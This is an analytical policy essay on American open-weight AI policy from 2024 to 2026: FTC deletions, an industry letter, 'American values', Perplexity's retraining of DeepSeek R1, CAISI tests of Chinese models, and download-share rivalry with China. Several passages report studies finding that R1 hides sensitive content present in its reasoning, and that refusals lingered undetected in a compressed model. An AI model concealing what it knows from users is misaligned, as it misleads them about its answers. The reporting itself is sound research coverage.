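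The plan also called for a review of the AI investigations that the FTC had begun under Khan, to make sure they did not rely on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*). The White House was therefore encouraging open models while asking whether the agency responsible for competition and consumer protection had gone too far.

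Then the FTC took down the staff post on open weights. Wired reported in October 2025 that the post had disappeared sometime in September, and Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* repeated this. Two other posts from Khan's time, both about harm to consumers from AI, had disappeared in August, and in March the agency had removed more than 300 posts. The FTC gave no reason for the latest deletions, and when Gizmodo asked for one, the agency sent an automatic reply about the government shutdown.

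The evidence suggests that the FTC did not delete the post because it rejected open weights. The White House had endorsed open models only two months earlier, using much the same term for them as Khan's staff. The FTC also deleted material unrelated to openness, which is consistent with officials removing Khan's views on AI in general. They may have disliked the post's warning about scams, its authors, or its case for competition, or they may not have read it closely. Still, the deletion shows that the FTC no longer wanted to present the argument as its own.

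The FTC's motive is harder to judge because it deleted the posts. Under Biden, the agency put warning labels on older guidance it disagreed with and left the text online. With a label, readers would at least have known that the agency had changed its mind. Common Dreams cites an unnamed source at the agency who told Wired that deleting the posts raised serious concerns under federal laws on records and open data. The staff's sentence about competition is still available in the NTIA report, which quoted it.

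Andrew Ferguson chaired the FTC when the post disappeared. Earlier, as a commissioner, he had written a statement partly agreeing with and partly dissenting from a staff report on AI partnerships and investments, the subject of the inquiry Khan had described at Y Combinator. The statement is about deals between companies, so it gives little indication of whether he thought open weights helped competition.

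### The industry letter of July 2026

Companies made the broader argument again when they feared new restrictions. American officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, which had 235 signatories by 2 August.

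The signatories claimed that open weights create competition among model developers and in chips, cloud computing, applications and services. They wrote that this competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to keep "the frontier plural".

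This version of the argument lacks the caution of 2024. Unlike NTIA, the signatories did not separate the market for applications from the market for the most advanced models, and they offered no figures for either. Kimi K3 gave them a better case on competition between model makers than NTIA had in 2024, but they did not mention it, and the word "China" does not appear in the letter.

Their argument that competition spreads the gains is weaker. If competition makes models cheap, users benefit from lower prices, as did the developers who moved to cheap open models in 2026. But the profits may move to chipmakers, who can keep much of the gain when models are cheap and the chips to run them remain scarce. A few suppliers could then hold great wealth and influence even if everyone has cheap AI.

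Several of those suppliers signed. Nvidia, AMD and Dell sell hardware that customers need whichever model they choose, and free weights leave them more money to spend on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, a market that NTIA said in 2024 benefits from open models. When Meta released Llama 2, a Microsoft spokesperson said that offering customers a choice of models would help extend Microsoft's position as the leading cloud platform for AI. In July 2024, the competition authorities had raised concerns about concentrated control of chips and computing power. The signatories also wanted more access to computing power, but they described concentration as a problem of closed models and asked for no action against chip or cloud companies.

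Other signatories have different reasons to favour open weights. Arcee and Reflection make open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, many of which would pay more for AI if they lost access to cheap open models. A commentary in Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) pointed out that these two investors had also led the creation of the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that signed the letter too. The first 25 signatories were therefore not all independent of one another. These interests do not make the argument false, but the number of signatures adds little support for it.

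OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading developers of closed models, did not sign the letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, called them the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend. Signing required little of them, so their support is less persuasive than a statement against their own interest would be. The letter committed nobody to publishing a model, both companies had already released some open weights, and Google sells cloud computing. OpenAI could also sign without changing its stated position. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios had described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, while an OpenAI spokesperson said it saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework.

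Anthropic refused to sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most useful testimony on competition, because he sells a closed model and had reason to play down the threat from open ones. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he disputed the letter's claims about safety but agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", a qualification close to NTIA's 2024 conclusion. He also said that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this had ever been his aim.

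David Sacks, one of the officials who had presented the Action Plan, attacked Anthropic for not signing. He wrote on X that the whole technology industry apart from Anthropic now favoured open-source AI (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). He exaggerated, since Apple is not on the longer list of signatories either. Sacks had also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves. If safety requirements made it too expensive for smaller developers to release models, the rules would entrench the companies that could afford to comply.

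Sacks and Khan both feared that a few companies would dominate AI. Khan blamed the firms' control of talent, data and computing power, and wanted the FTC to act against it. Sacks blamed regulation that developers of closed models might use to their advantage, and wanted less of it. It is unclear whether he was speaking for the government, since Axios called him a White House adviser in July 2026, while Constantin called him a former one. A post on X and an industry letter show that the argument still had powerful advocates, but they don't make it government policy again.

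## From democratic values to American values

The Action Plan barely addresses how many companies control AI, but its call for open models "founded on American values" implies that the makers' nationality matters. NTIA had made a similar argument about "democratic values" a year earlier. Both arguments hold only if a model carries its makers' values and anyone who builds on its weights takes on some of those values.

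### How values get into the weights

After a model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers. This stage largely determines which questions the model refuses and how it treats disputed subjects. In 2023 the Chinese government ordered developers to train their models to follow "core socialist values", which The Washington Times (2025) called a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. China also requires models' output to be true and reliable, but *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article on an attempt to undo this training, reports that the political requirement tends to take precedence when the two conflict.

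DeepSeek's R1 seems to have learned to withhold information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 topics that the model often censors. In nearly every case, sensitive terms appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

A developer's nationality does not determine how much its models censor their answers. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to make R1 censor itself. V3 censored its answers significantly less often, although the same company made both models under the same laws.

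### Democratic values in 2024

*Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, argued cautiously that if the United States led in AI and other countries built on its open models, this "may increase the likelihood" that many of the most advanced systems would uphold democratic values. Training techniques, security protections and deployment strategies would spread with the models. NTIA also expected wide use of American models to help the United States set global norms and encourage AI tools "that promote the enjoyment of human rights".

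NTIA did not define democratic values or treat them as exclusively American. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as like-minded economies that supported open models, and thought working with such partners could promote human rights. A model from France's Mistral could therefore serve the same values as one from Meta.

NTIA added that it was "not a given" that applications built on open weights would preserve democratic values. NTIA did not explain why, but a government that can fine-tune an American model to speak its language can also fine-tune it to avoid criticizing the government.

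### American values in July 2025

The Action Plan does not define American values in its paragraphs on open models, so the best guide to the term is the section just before them, which AGORA reproduces under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". In that section, the White House asks for AI systems built "with freedom of speech and expression in mind", and for federal agencies to buy AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

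Its instructions to agencies are more specific. One is to remove references to misinformation and other subjects from the federal guidance on AI risk, although CSET noted that the guidance did not specifically mention misinformation. Another is to limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The government is also to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In practice, "American values" meant free expression and opposition to both the progressive bias that the administration saw in American models and the party line in Chinese ones.

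Trump put the contracting rule into effect through Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, one of three executive orders he signed alongside the plan. "Woke" is a mostly hostile term for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. The order works through procurement, so it gives developers a reason to change their models only if they want to sell to the government. A company that publishes weights and has no federal customers can give its model any political slant. The order might still affect open models indirectly, because a company that sells one model and gives away another may train them in similar ways.

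The White House also wanted government policy not to interfere with free expression in AI. It could reply that the government, as a customer, may choose what to buy without restricting what others publish. But someone in government has to decide which answers are objective, and a developer that depends on federal contracts will pay attention to that decision.

### Vance on bias and open models

JD Vance complained about political bias in AI before he became vice president. In February 2024, Google released a version of its closed model Gemini that drew Vikings and America's founding fathers as black. Vance and two other Republican senators demanded an explanation. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI*, published by Senator Lummis's office, also cites Gemini's refusal to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society.

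NonZero Newsletter connected this complaint with Vance's support for open models. People can customise an open model to suit their own politics, whereas Gemini's users had to wait for Google to change it. On this view, open weights help because they prevent any one developer from choosing values for everyone.

Vance's best-documented comment on regulation from 2024 was about competition. At a Senate hearing, he worried that rules made under pressure from the leading AI companies would benefit those companies and not "the American consumer". Supporters of open models also shared a blunter quote, "The solution is open source", but VentureBeat could not verify it from the hearing transcript.

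In February 2025, Vance told an international summit in Paris, "We feel very strongly that AI must remain free from ideological bias" (Fox News, 2025). He added that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. He brought up the Gemini pictures again, but also said that Americans could be trusted to think for themselves and debate in an open marketplace of ideas. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, found this muddled, since anyone who puts free speech first should presumably tolerate ridiculous pictures.

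The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, which Fortune (2025) quoted as protecting "human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity" and other interests. The refusal fits the move away from NTIA's language, but a commitment to human rights may mean little in such a document, since China signed it.

Vance's two positions are hard to reconcile. If open weights are valuable because users can change a model's values, the values it starts with matter less, but they matter a great deal if American systems must be free of bias from the start. The Action Plan's call for models "founded on" American values reflects the second position.

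The plan still supports free expression and opposes authoritarian control, as NTIA did. But its paragraphs on open models don't mention human rights or democratic allies, and where it discusses bias elsewhere, it means ideological bias. The White House has therefore recast the argument. Evidence that American models discriminate against minorities would have weakened NTIA's version, whereas the White House's is more vulnerable to evidence that they lean left.

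A study by the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall and colleagues, described in iTiger's *J.D. Vance calls AI a 'communist technology.'*, found that Americans, even Democrats, perceived nearly all the models it covered as significantly left-leaning, including Meta's open-weight Llama. The study measured how people perceived the answers, so it does not show that the answers were wrong. But it suggests that a model from an American developer won't necessarily reflect what the administration means by American values. Hall also found that most models seemed more neutral when told to be, so some of a model's politics can be changed without changing its weights.

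### Retraining R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, which tested how firmly a model's values are fixed. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence, and published the weights.

Perplexity's experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. The company then built a classifier, a program that sorts text, to find questions on those topics in several languages. After removing any that contained personal information, Perplexity had 40,000 prompts. It wrote a factual answer to each, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. Sherwood News quoted examples from the chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, of questions that the new model would answer, including "Who is Xi Jinping?" and how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price.

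To measure the change, Perplexity put about 1,000 sensitive questions to several models and had people and AI judges look for evasion and censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the questions, and R1 1776 censored none. V3 censored about 73%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o none. The retraining had little effect on the model's ability. R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of R1 on three of four public tests, and about one point lower on competition mathematics problems.

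Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page from which users download the model, describes it as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The test does not establish this, because a model can answer every question directly and still be wrong or one-sided. Perplexity also chose the questions itself. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* pointed out that the company has not disclosed where it got the replacement answers. The model's values on those 300 topics now reflect what Perplexity's staff and their sources considered factual, but on other subjects it is still largely DeepSeek's model.

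*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched for subjects that several models refuse to discuss. One of the models was a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained the original model, Llama 3.3, in the United States, DeepSeek retrained it for reasoning, and Perplexity then retrained DeepSeek's version to remove the censorship.

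The original Llama discussed Taiwan, human rights and China's political system, but DeepSeek's version refused to discuss any of them. A Chinese company had built on American weights and produced a model that no longer answered questions about human rights, which is the possibility NTIA had warned about. Rager and colleagues could not tell whether DeepSeek had deliberately trained in each refusal or the model had generalised from other training.

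Perplexity's version answered these questions at full precision. When the researchers ran a compressed version, with its weights stored less precisely, it refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version to customers while testing the full one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

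The experiments show that a developer can change a model's political behaviour in either direction but may not notice when the change is incomplete. The old refusals had remained in the weights, and Perplexity's own evaluation did not detect them.

### The government's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Chinese models, as the Action Plan had instructed. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and replaced the Biden-era AI Safety Institute in June 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

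NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, mostly of ability and security. For the political part, it asked the models what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called "politically sensitive questions" and counted answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models.

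The underlying percentages are fairly small. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The gap in English was only about twofold. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so the results were not due to a filter on DeepSeek's website, and the test was a fair one of the claim that a model's weights carry its values.

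Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from the whole evaluation that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The political results do not support that conclusion for foreign AI in general, because DeepSeek's were the only foreign models CAISI tested.

Eric Hartford, who makes open models with their restrictions removed, attacked the report as protectionism. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias and had used private benchmarks that outsiders could not reproduce. He also complained that it had left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral's. The inclusion of gpt-oss, which is open-weight, weakens that last complaint, though one model is a small sample. MeriTalk noted that the report also omitted Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

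Hartford's complaint about American bias matters most for the values argument. CAISI could show that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese government's claims more often than American models do. But showing that the American models are neutral, or that they reflect American values, would require a matching test of claims that the American government favours, which the Action Plan had not called for.

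CAISI's later work suggests a weaker link between a model's origin and its values. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and that it censored very little in Spanish and Arabic. In an audit described by CEPA, six models answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Those claims may have come from Russian text in the training data, in which case DeepSeek's Chinese origin had little to do with them.

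### Whether users keep the defaults

R1 1776 is a problem for anyone who uses national values to argue for open weights. Anyone who can modify a model can also replace its original values, so a closed model is arguably a better way to spread its maker's values.

The usual answer is that most people never change the defaults. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* welcomed Perplexity's work but questioned how many developers would look for the retrained version instead of the original. Perplexity's download page showed a respectable 57,030 downloads in a month, but that figure measures copies, not users, and doesn't show how many people chose the original. The answer is still plausible. A company that wants a coding assistant has little reason to check how the model handles questions about Taiwan, and even Perplexity, which did check, missed refusals in the version it was selling.

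Defaults may also matter outside politics. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, described research suggesting that DeepSeek's political biases, rather than poor training data, had led it to write insecure code. If that is right, users could be affected without asking a political question, and retraining on 300 censored topics might not be enough. But this claim needs more evidence than the claim of censorship does, because a model can write insecure code for many ordinary reasons.

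If most users do keep the defaults, American open models would spread the values that Meta or OpenAI trained into them, including whatever political lean Hall's respondents noticed. The government would not choose those values, though the White House could influence them through federal contracts. Users who disliked the result could then retrain the model, as Perplexity did with R1.

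## Rivalry with China before and after DeepSeek

The geostrategic argument for open weights holds that a country gains influence when the world builds on its open models, so its government should want its companies to publish good ones. American models can spread American values only if people in other countries build on them, and those people may choose Chinese models instead. The Action Plan used the term "geostrategic value" in July 2025, but officials and analysts had worked out the argument a year earlier, under Biden.

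### The argument in 2024

NTIA thought that publishing weights could lead other countries to build their AI industries around American models. A country needs data centres, trained engineers and startups to produce its own models, and these take years and a great deal of money to develop. If good American models are free, foreign governments and companies may decide not to build their own. NTIA hoped that developing countries would then use models from "countries of concern" (rivals such as China) "less, if at all".

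In the same chapter, NTIA described what those rivals could gain from American weights. A Chinese company that starts from an American model saves the cost of training and can spend the money on its products. Its engineers can also study the model to learn how the developer designed and trained it. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, had given NTIA the example of leading Chinese laboratories that copied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama and produced models that performed about as well.

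Armed forces could use open models to recognise targets, simulate combat or coordinate swarms of drones. These models suit military work because they can run without a network connection and the developer cannot see who is using them. NTIA also worried that open models could weaken export controls on advanced chips, which the United States uses to limit China's computing power. A rival needs fewer chips if it can download a trained model instead of training one of the same quality.

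NTIA did not know how large these risks were, and called the marginal risk to military research unknown. It also noted that hackers linked to foreign governments had used OpenAI's closed models, so such groups do not always prefer open ones.

Some advocates outside government were more confident. Just Security's *Open Source AI*, an essay that CNAS also posted in June 2024, compared AI with Linux and the programming language Python, on which much of the world's software depends. It predicted that whoever controlled the open-source AI ecosystem would have "a powerful influence on our shared digital future". It attributed part of China's interest in openness to American restrictions, which had pushed Chinese companies towards technology that Washington could not cut off. It warned that Western governments could restrict their own open models for safety reasons and leave Chinese companies to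 supply everyone else.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued along similar lines in an open letter on 23 July 2024, a year before the Action Plan. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because adversaries are good at espionage and few technology companies could stop them from stealing a file that fits on a thumb drive. He expected a world of closed models to leave the best ones with a few large companies and America's rivals, while startups and universities went without. This argument depends on how well companies guard their weights, which they can improve. Publication also spreads a model further than theft does, because it gives the model to every company and laboratory in China and not only to the government.

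### Llama in Chinese military research

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted an early version of Llama for military use. Their tool, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects.

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded that Congress needed to pass the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands". According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, an essay published within a week of the report, the bill could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing weights.

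Meta called the PLA's use of Llama "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The blog post *The Open Source Trap* dismissed this response as meaningless because Meta had no way to enforce the policy. On 4 November Meta said that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama too. The American military may well have had more to gain from this than the PLA gained from ChatBIT. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* found preliminary reasons to think that a variety of open models would help the Defense Department buy from competing suppliers and run AI securely.

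The report confirmed that researchers linked to the PLA would use American weights, as NTIA had expected. It did not show that the weights gave China an ability it would otherwise have lacked. Just Security pointed out that the model they used dated from early 2023, and that by late 2024 China had several models of its own that matched or surpassed American releases. The research paper describing the tool is also not evidence that soldiers relied on it.

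### Publish or withhold

McCaul and Zuckerberg agreed that the United States was in a contest with China, but McCaul wanted to withhold American models so that China could not use them, while Zuckerberg wanted to publish them so that other countries would build on them. In a Lawfare podcast, Ben Brooks warned that cutting off American open technology would leave a "vacuum" for China and others to fill.

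Publishing a model can both help a rival and win foreign users. Which effect matters more depends largely on who leads in open models.

If American open models are two years ahead of anything China can build, publishing them gives China two years of progress. The US loses relatively little influence at first by withholding them, because foreign users have no equally good alternative. The case for withholding is much weaker if a Chinese company has published a model that is just as good, because withholding the American one then denies China very little and foreign users will download the Chinese model. The case for publishing still requires some evidence that a country gains influence when foreigners use its models.

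American companies may have closed models that are better than anyone's open ones. Publishing those would give China something new even if Chinese and American open models were equally capable. A Chinese lead in open models is therefore a reason to publish American models of similar ability, but not the most advanced ones.

NTIA assumed in its report that the United States led. The essayists on Just Security already doubted this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. By those scores, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. NTIA's assumption was therefore reasonable in July 2024 but out of date before Biden left office.

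### The release of R1

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. It trained its V3 model to work through a problem in writing before answering, and released the resulting model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It also published six smaller models, made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's output.

R1's closest rival was o1, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2%. On graduate-level science questions, o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price per output token.

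The cost of making the model was long disputed. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many commentators compared this with the $100 million or so that OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. But DeepSeek had said that its figure covered only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments, data, salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The two figures are compatible, since a company can own expensive machines and use them only briefly for any one model. In September 2025 DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000, again for computing alone.

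The dispute mattered in Washington because of the chip controls. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with American limits on sales to China, but the United States later banned its sale there too. If DeepSeek could match o1 cheaply on such chips, the controls had achieved less than officials hoped, and withholding weights would probably achieve even less. Limits on chips could still slow DeepSeek down if it needed more than a billion dollars' worth of hardware.

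On 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. That cut the company's value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The fall is poor evidence about national power, but it made R1 front-page news and a political problem.

Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call and added that cheaper methods could be good for American companies too. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for Commerce Secretary, took a harder line at his Senate hearing on 29 January, complaining that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and Meta's open models and saying that China should stop using American tools to compete with the United States. His position was close to McCaul's, and he was about to run the department that includes NTIA. The next day the centre-left think tank Third Way took the opposite view in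 *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025). After R1's release, people still disagreed about which policy followed from rivalry with China, and support for openness on national security grounds extended beyond Trump's party.

DeepSeek's R1 weakened the case for withholding American models. A Chinese company had openly released a model close to the best American ones, so a ban on American releases of similar ability could no longer keep such models from China. Supporters of withholding could still reply that DeepSeek had learned from Llama and other published American work, and that earlier secrecy would have slowed it. That may be true, but secrecy after January 2025 could not undo what DeepSeek had already learned.

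The case for publishing gained less from R1. The release showed that a little-known company could win users around the world in days by giving away a strong model, but it brought China more attention than influence over those users. Perplexity, for example, took only a month to publish a version without the Chinese censorship.

### "Geostrategic value"

The Action Plan's version of the argument, made in two sentences, is that open models have geostrategic value because companies and academics around the world may adopt them as standards. The plan's two paragraphs on open models do not name China, but Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interpreted them as a challenge to China's lead in open-source AI. It found the support for openness surprising, but not the motive.

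NTIA's earlier argument that wide use of American models would help the United States set global norms carried over. But NTIA had described how to benefit from a lead, whereas the White House wrote that "we need to ensure America has leading open models". The White House also left NTIA's warnings about rival militaries and chip controls out of its case for open models.

The administration encouraged companies to publish models but kept restricting hardware. According to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the administration had made no major changes to Biden's export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment by late August 2026. This policy makes sense if China mainly lacks chips and already has good models, but less sense if, as NTIA feared, free American models reduce a rival's need for chips.

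Officials disagreed about openness when the plan came out. Semafor reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States had shared. That concern is a reason to withhold American models. But officials were also disturbed that American startups were using DeepSeek's model, which is a reason to publish American models that startups would prefer, as the plan encouraged.

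Nathan Lambert, the researcher who wrote the Interconnects commentary on the plan, was already campaigning for "The American DeepSeek Project", which he had given himself about 18 months to finish. In August 2025 he relaunched the campaign as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. It called for investment in American laboratories that would train open models on 10,000 or more advanced chips. Because the plan left leading companies free to keep their models closed, Lambert wanted organisations whose main purpose was to release strong open ones, but the plan offered no money for such organisations.

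On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was excited for the world to build on American open technology based on democratic values, wording closer to NTIA's than to the White House's.

OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the White House published its plan, but the plan probably did not cause the release. Within two weeks of R1's release, Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. The company announced in March that it would publish a model, then postponed it twice. Competition from DeepSeek explains this sequence better than White House policy does. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private. Publishing models that can compete with Chinese open ones while withholding the best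 is roughly what proponents of the geostrategic argument recommend.

### How many people use Chinese and American models

By 2026 Chinese open models were ahead of American ones on every common measure of use. The most detailed count comes from Lambert and Brand, who tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They obtained older download figures from the site, removed suspicious spikes, and recorded new totals every day from July 2025. They assigned each model to a country by its developer's headquarters.

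Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. China passed the United States in late July 2025, at about the time the Action Plan came out. Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or adapting existing ones. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models. Derivatives are arguably better evidence for the geostrategic argument than downloads, because each one means that someone chose a model to build on.

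Other researchers used different samples and found smaller gaps. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* summarised Hugging Face's spring report, in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American models for 36.5%. A study described in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covered only popular new models and put China's share at 44.2% and the United States' at 27.9%. Including older models raises the American share because developers still download versions of Llama that Meta published years ago.

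*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers instead. Among papers that used a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices. Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9%, and gpt-oss in 0.7%. The Action Plan had named academic research as a field where open models could become global standards, and Alibaba was much closer to setting one there than any American company was.

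None of these figures measures use directly. A program that fetches the same model every time it runs a test adds thousands of downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for years adds one. People can also get models from sites other than Hugging Face, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but found the same trend in their other evidence. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that attracts developers who compare prices, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. Lambert campaigns for American open models, which gives him a reason to draw attention to China's lead, but the other researchers found a lead too.

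China's total also depends heavily on one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. Without them, Chinese developers would have been far behind the United States. Much of Qwen's popularity comes from small models, which run on ordinary computers and which automated tests download repeatedly. To correct for this, Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size and age. Their results suggest that American companies could still attract users to a good large open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its own.

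Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* took the strength of gpt-oss as a sign that the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026. That had not happened by September. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reported that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. It also cited an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The most capable closed models were American, so the United States could still withhold capabilities that open-weight models did not yet have.

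### From use to influence

The geostrategic argument also needs a reason why popularity abroad would give a government influence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, described one way a lead in open models could grow. Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge little for access, so more people use them. These users improve and adapt the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. This process does not explain how Beijing would use the lead.

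An article in Lawfare compared open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to win telecoms contracts abroad. One Chinese supplier entered Ethiopia's market with cheap equipment. The country came to depend on it, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position. Similarly, a free model could lead a country to buy the chips, data centres and services needed to run it.

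One weakness of the comparison is that a telecoms company can stop supplying parts or maintenance, whereas a developer cannot switch off weights that a foreign ministry has already downloaded. Michael Kratsios promoted open models on this basis at an Asia-Pacific ministerial meeting in 2025, where, according to the Wilson Center, he connected them with sovereignty, privacy and customisation. The independence that may attract foreign governments to open models also makes those governments harder to pressure. Any influence would have to come from less direct sources, such as engineers' habits, technical standards, sales of related products and demand for the next version.

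In October 2026 the Chinese government showed some doubt about giving models away when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not API access. DeepSeek and MiniMax then completed a registration that let them publish models and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). CNAS saw the proposal as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

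The proposal gives Beijing a choice similar to the one Washington faced in 2024. China now leads in open models, and its officials have begun to worry about what publishing them gives to others. If China withholds its best models, American developers will find it easier to win back foreign users. The rules were still a draft in October, and the two registrations suggest that Beijing wanted to supervise open releases rather than end them.

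### What Washington did

The Wilson Center reviewed all 103 of the Action Plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had fully delivered a public result for seven and partly carried out 54. The proposed market in computing power did not exist.

The government put more effort into selling American technology abroad than into giving it away. Its American AI Exports Program supports groups of companies that offer foreign customers a package of chips, data centres, models and software. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) summarised the rationale: a country that builds the world's AI infrastructure will help shape its standards and markets. This is the geostrategic argument applied to paid products instead of free weights. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by late August but had named no winning packages, so this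 route to influence was also untested.

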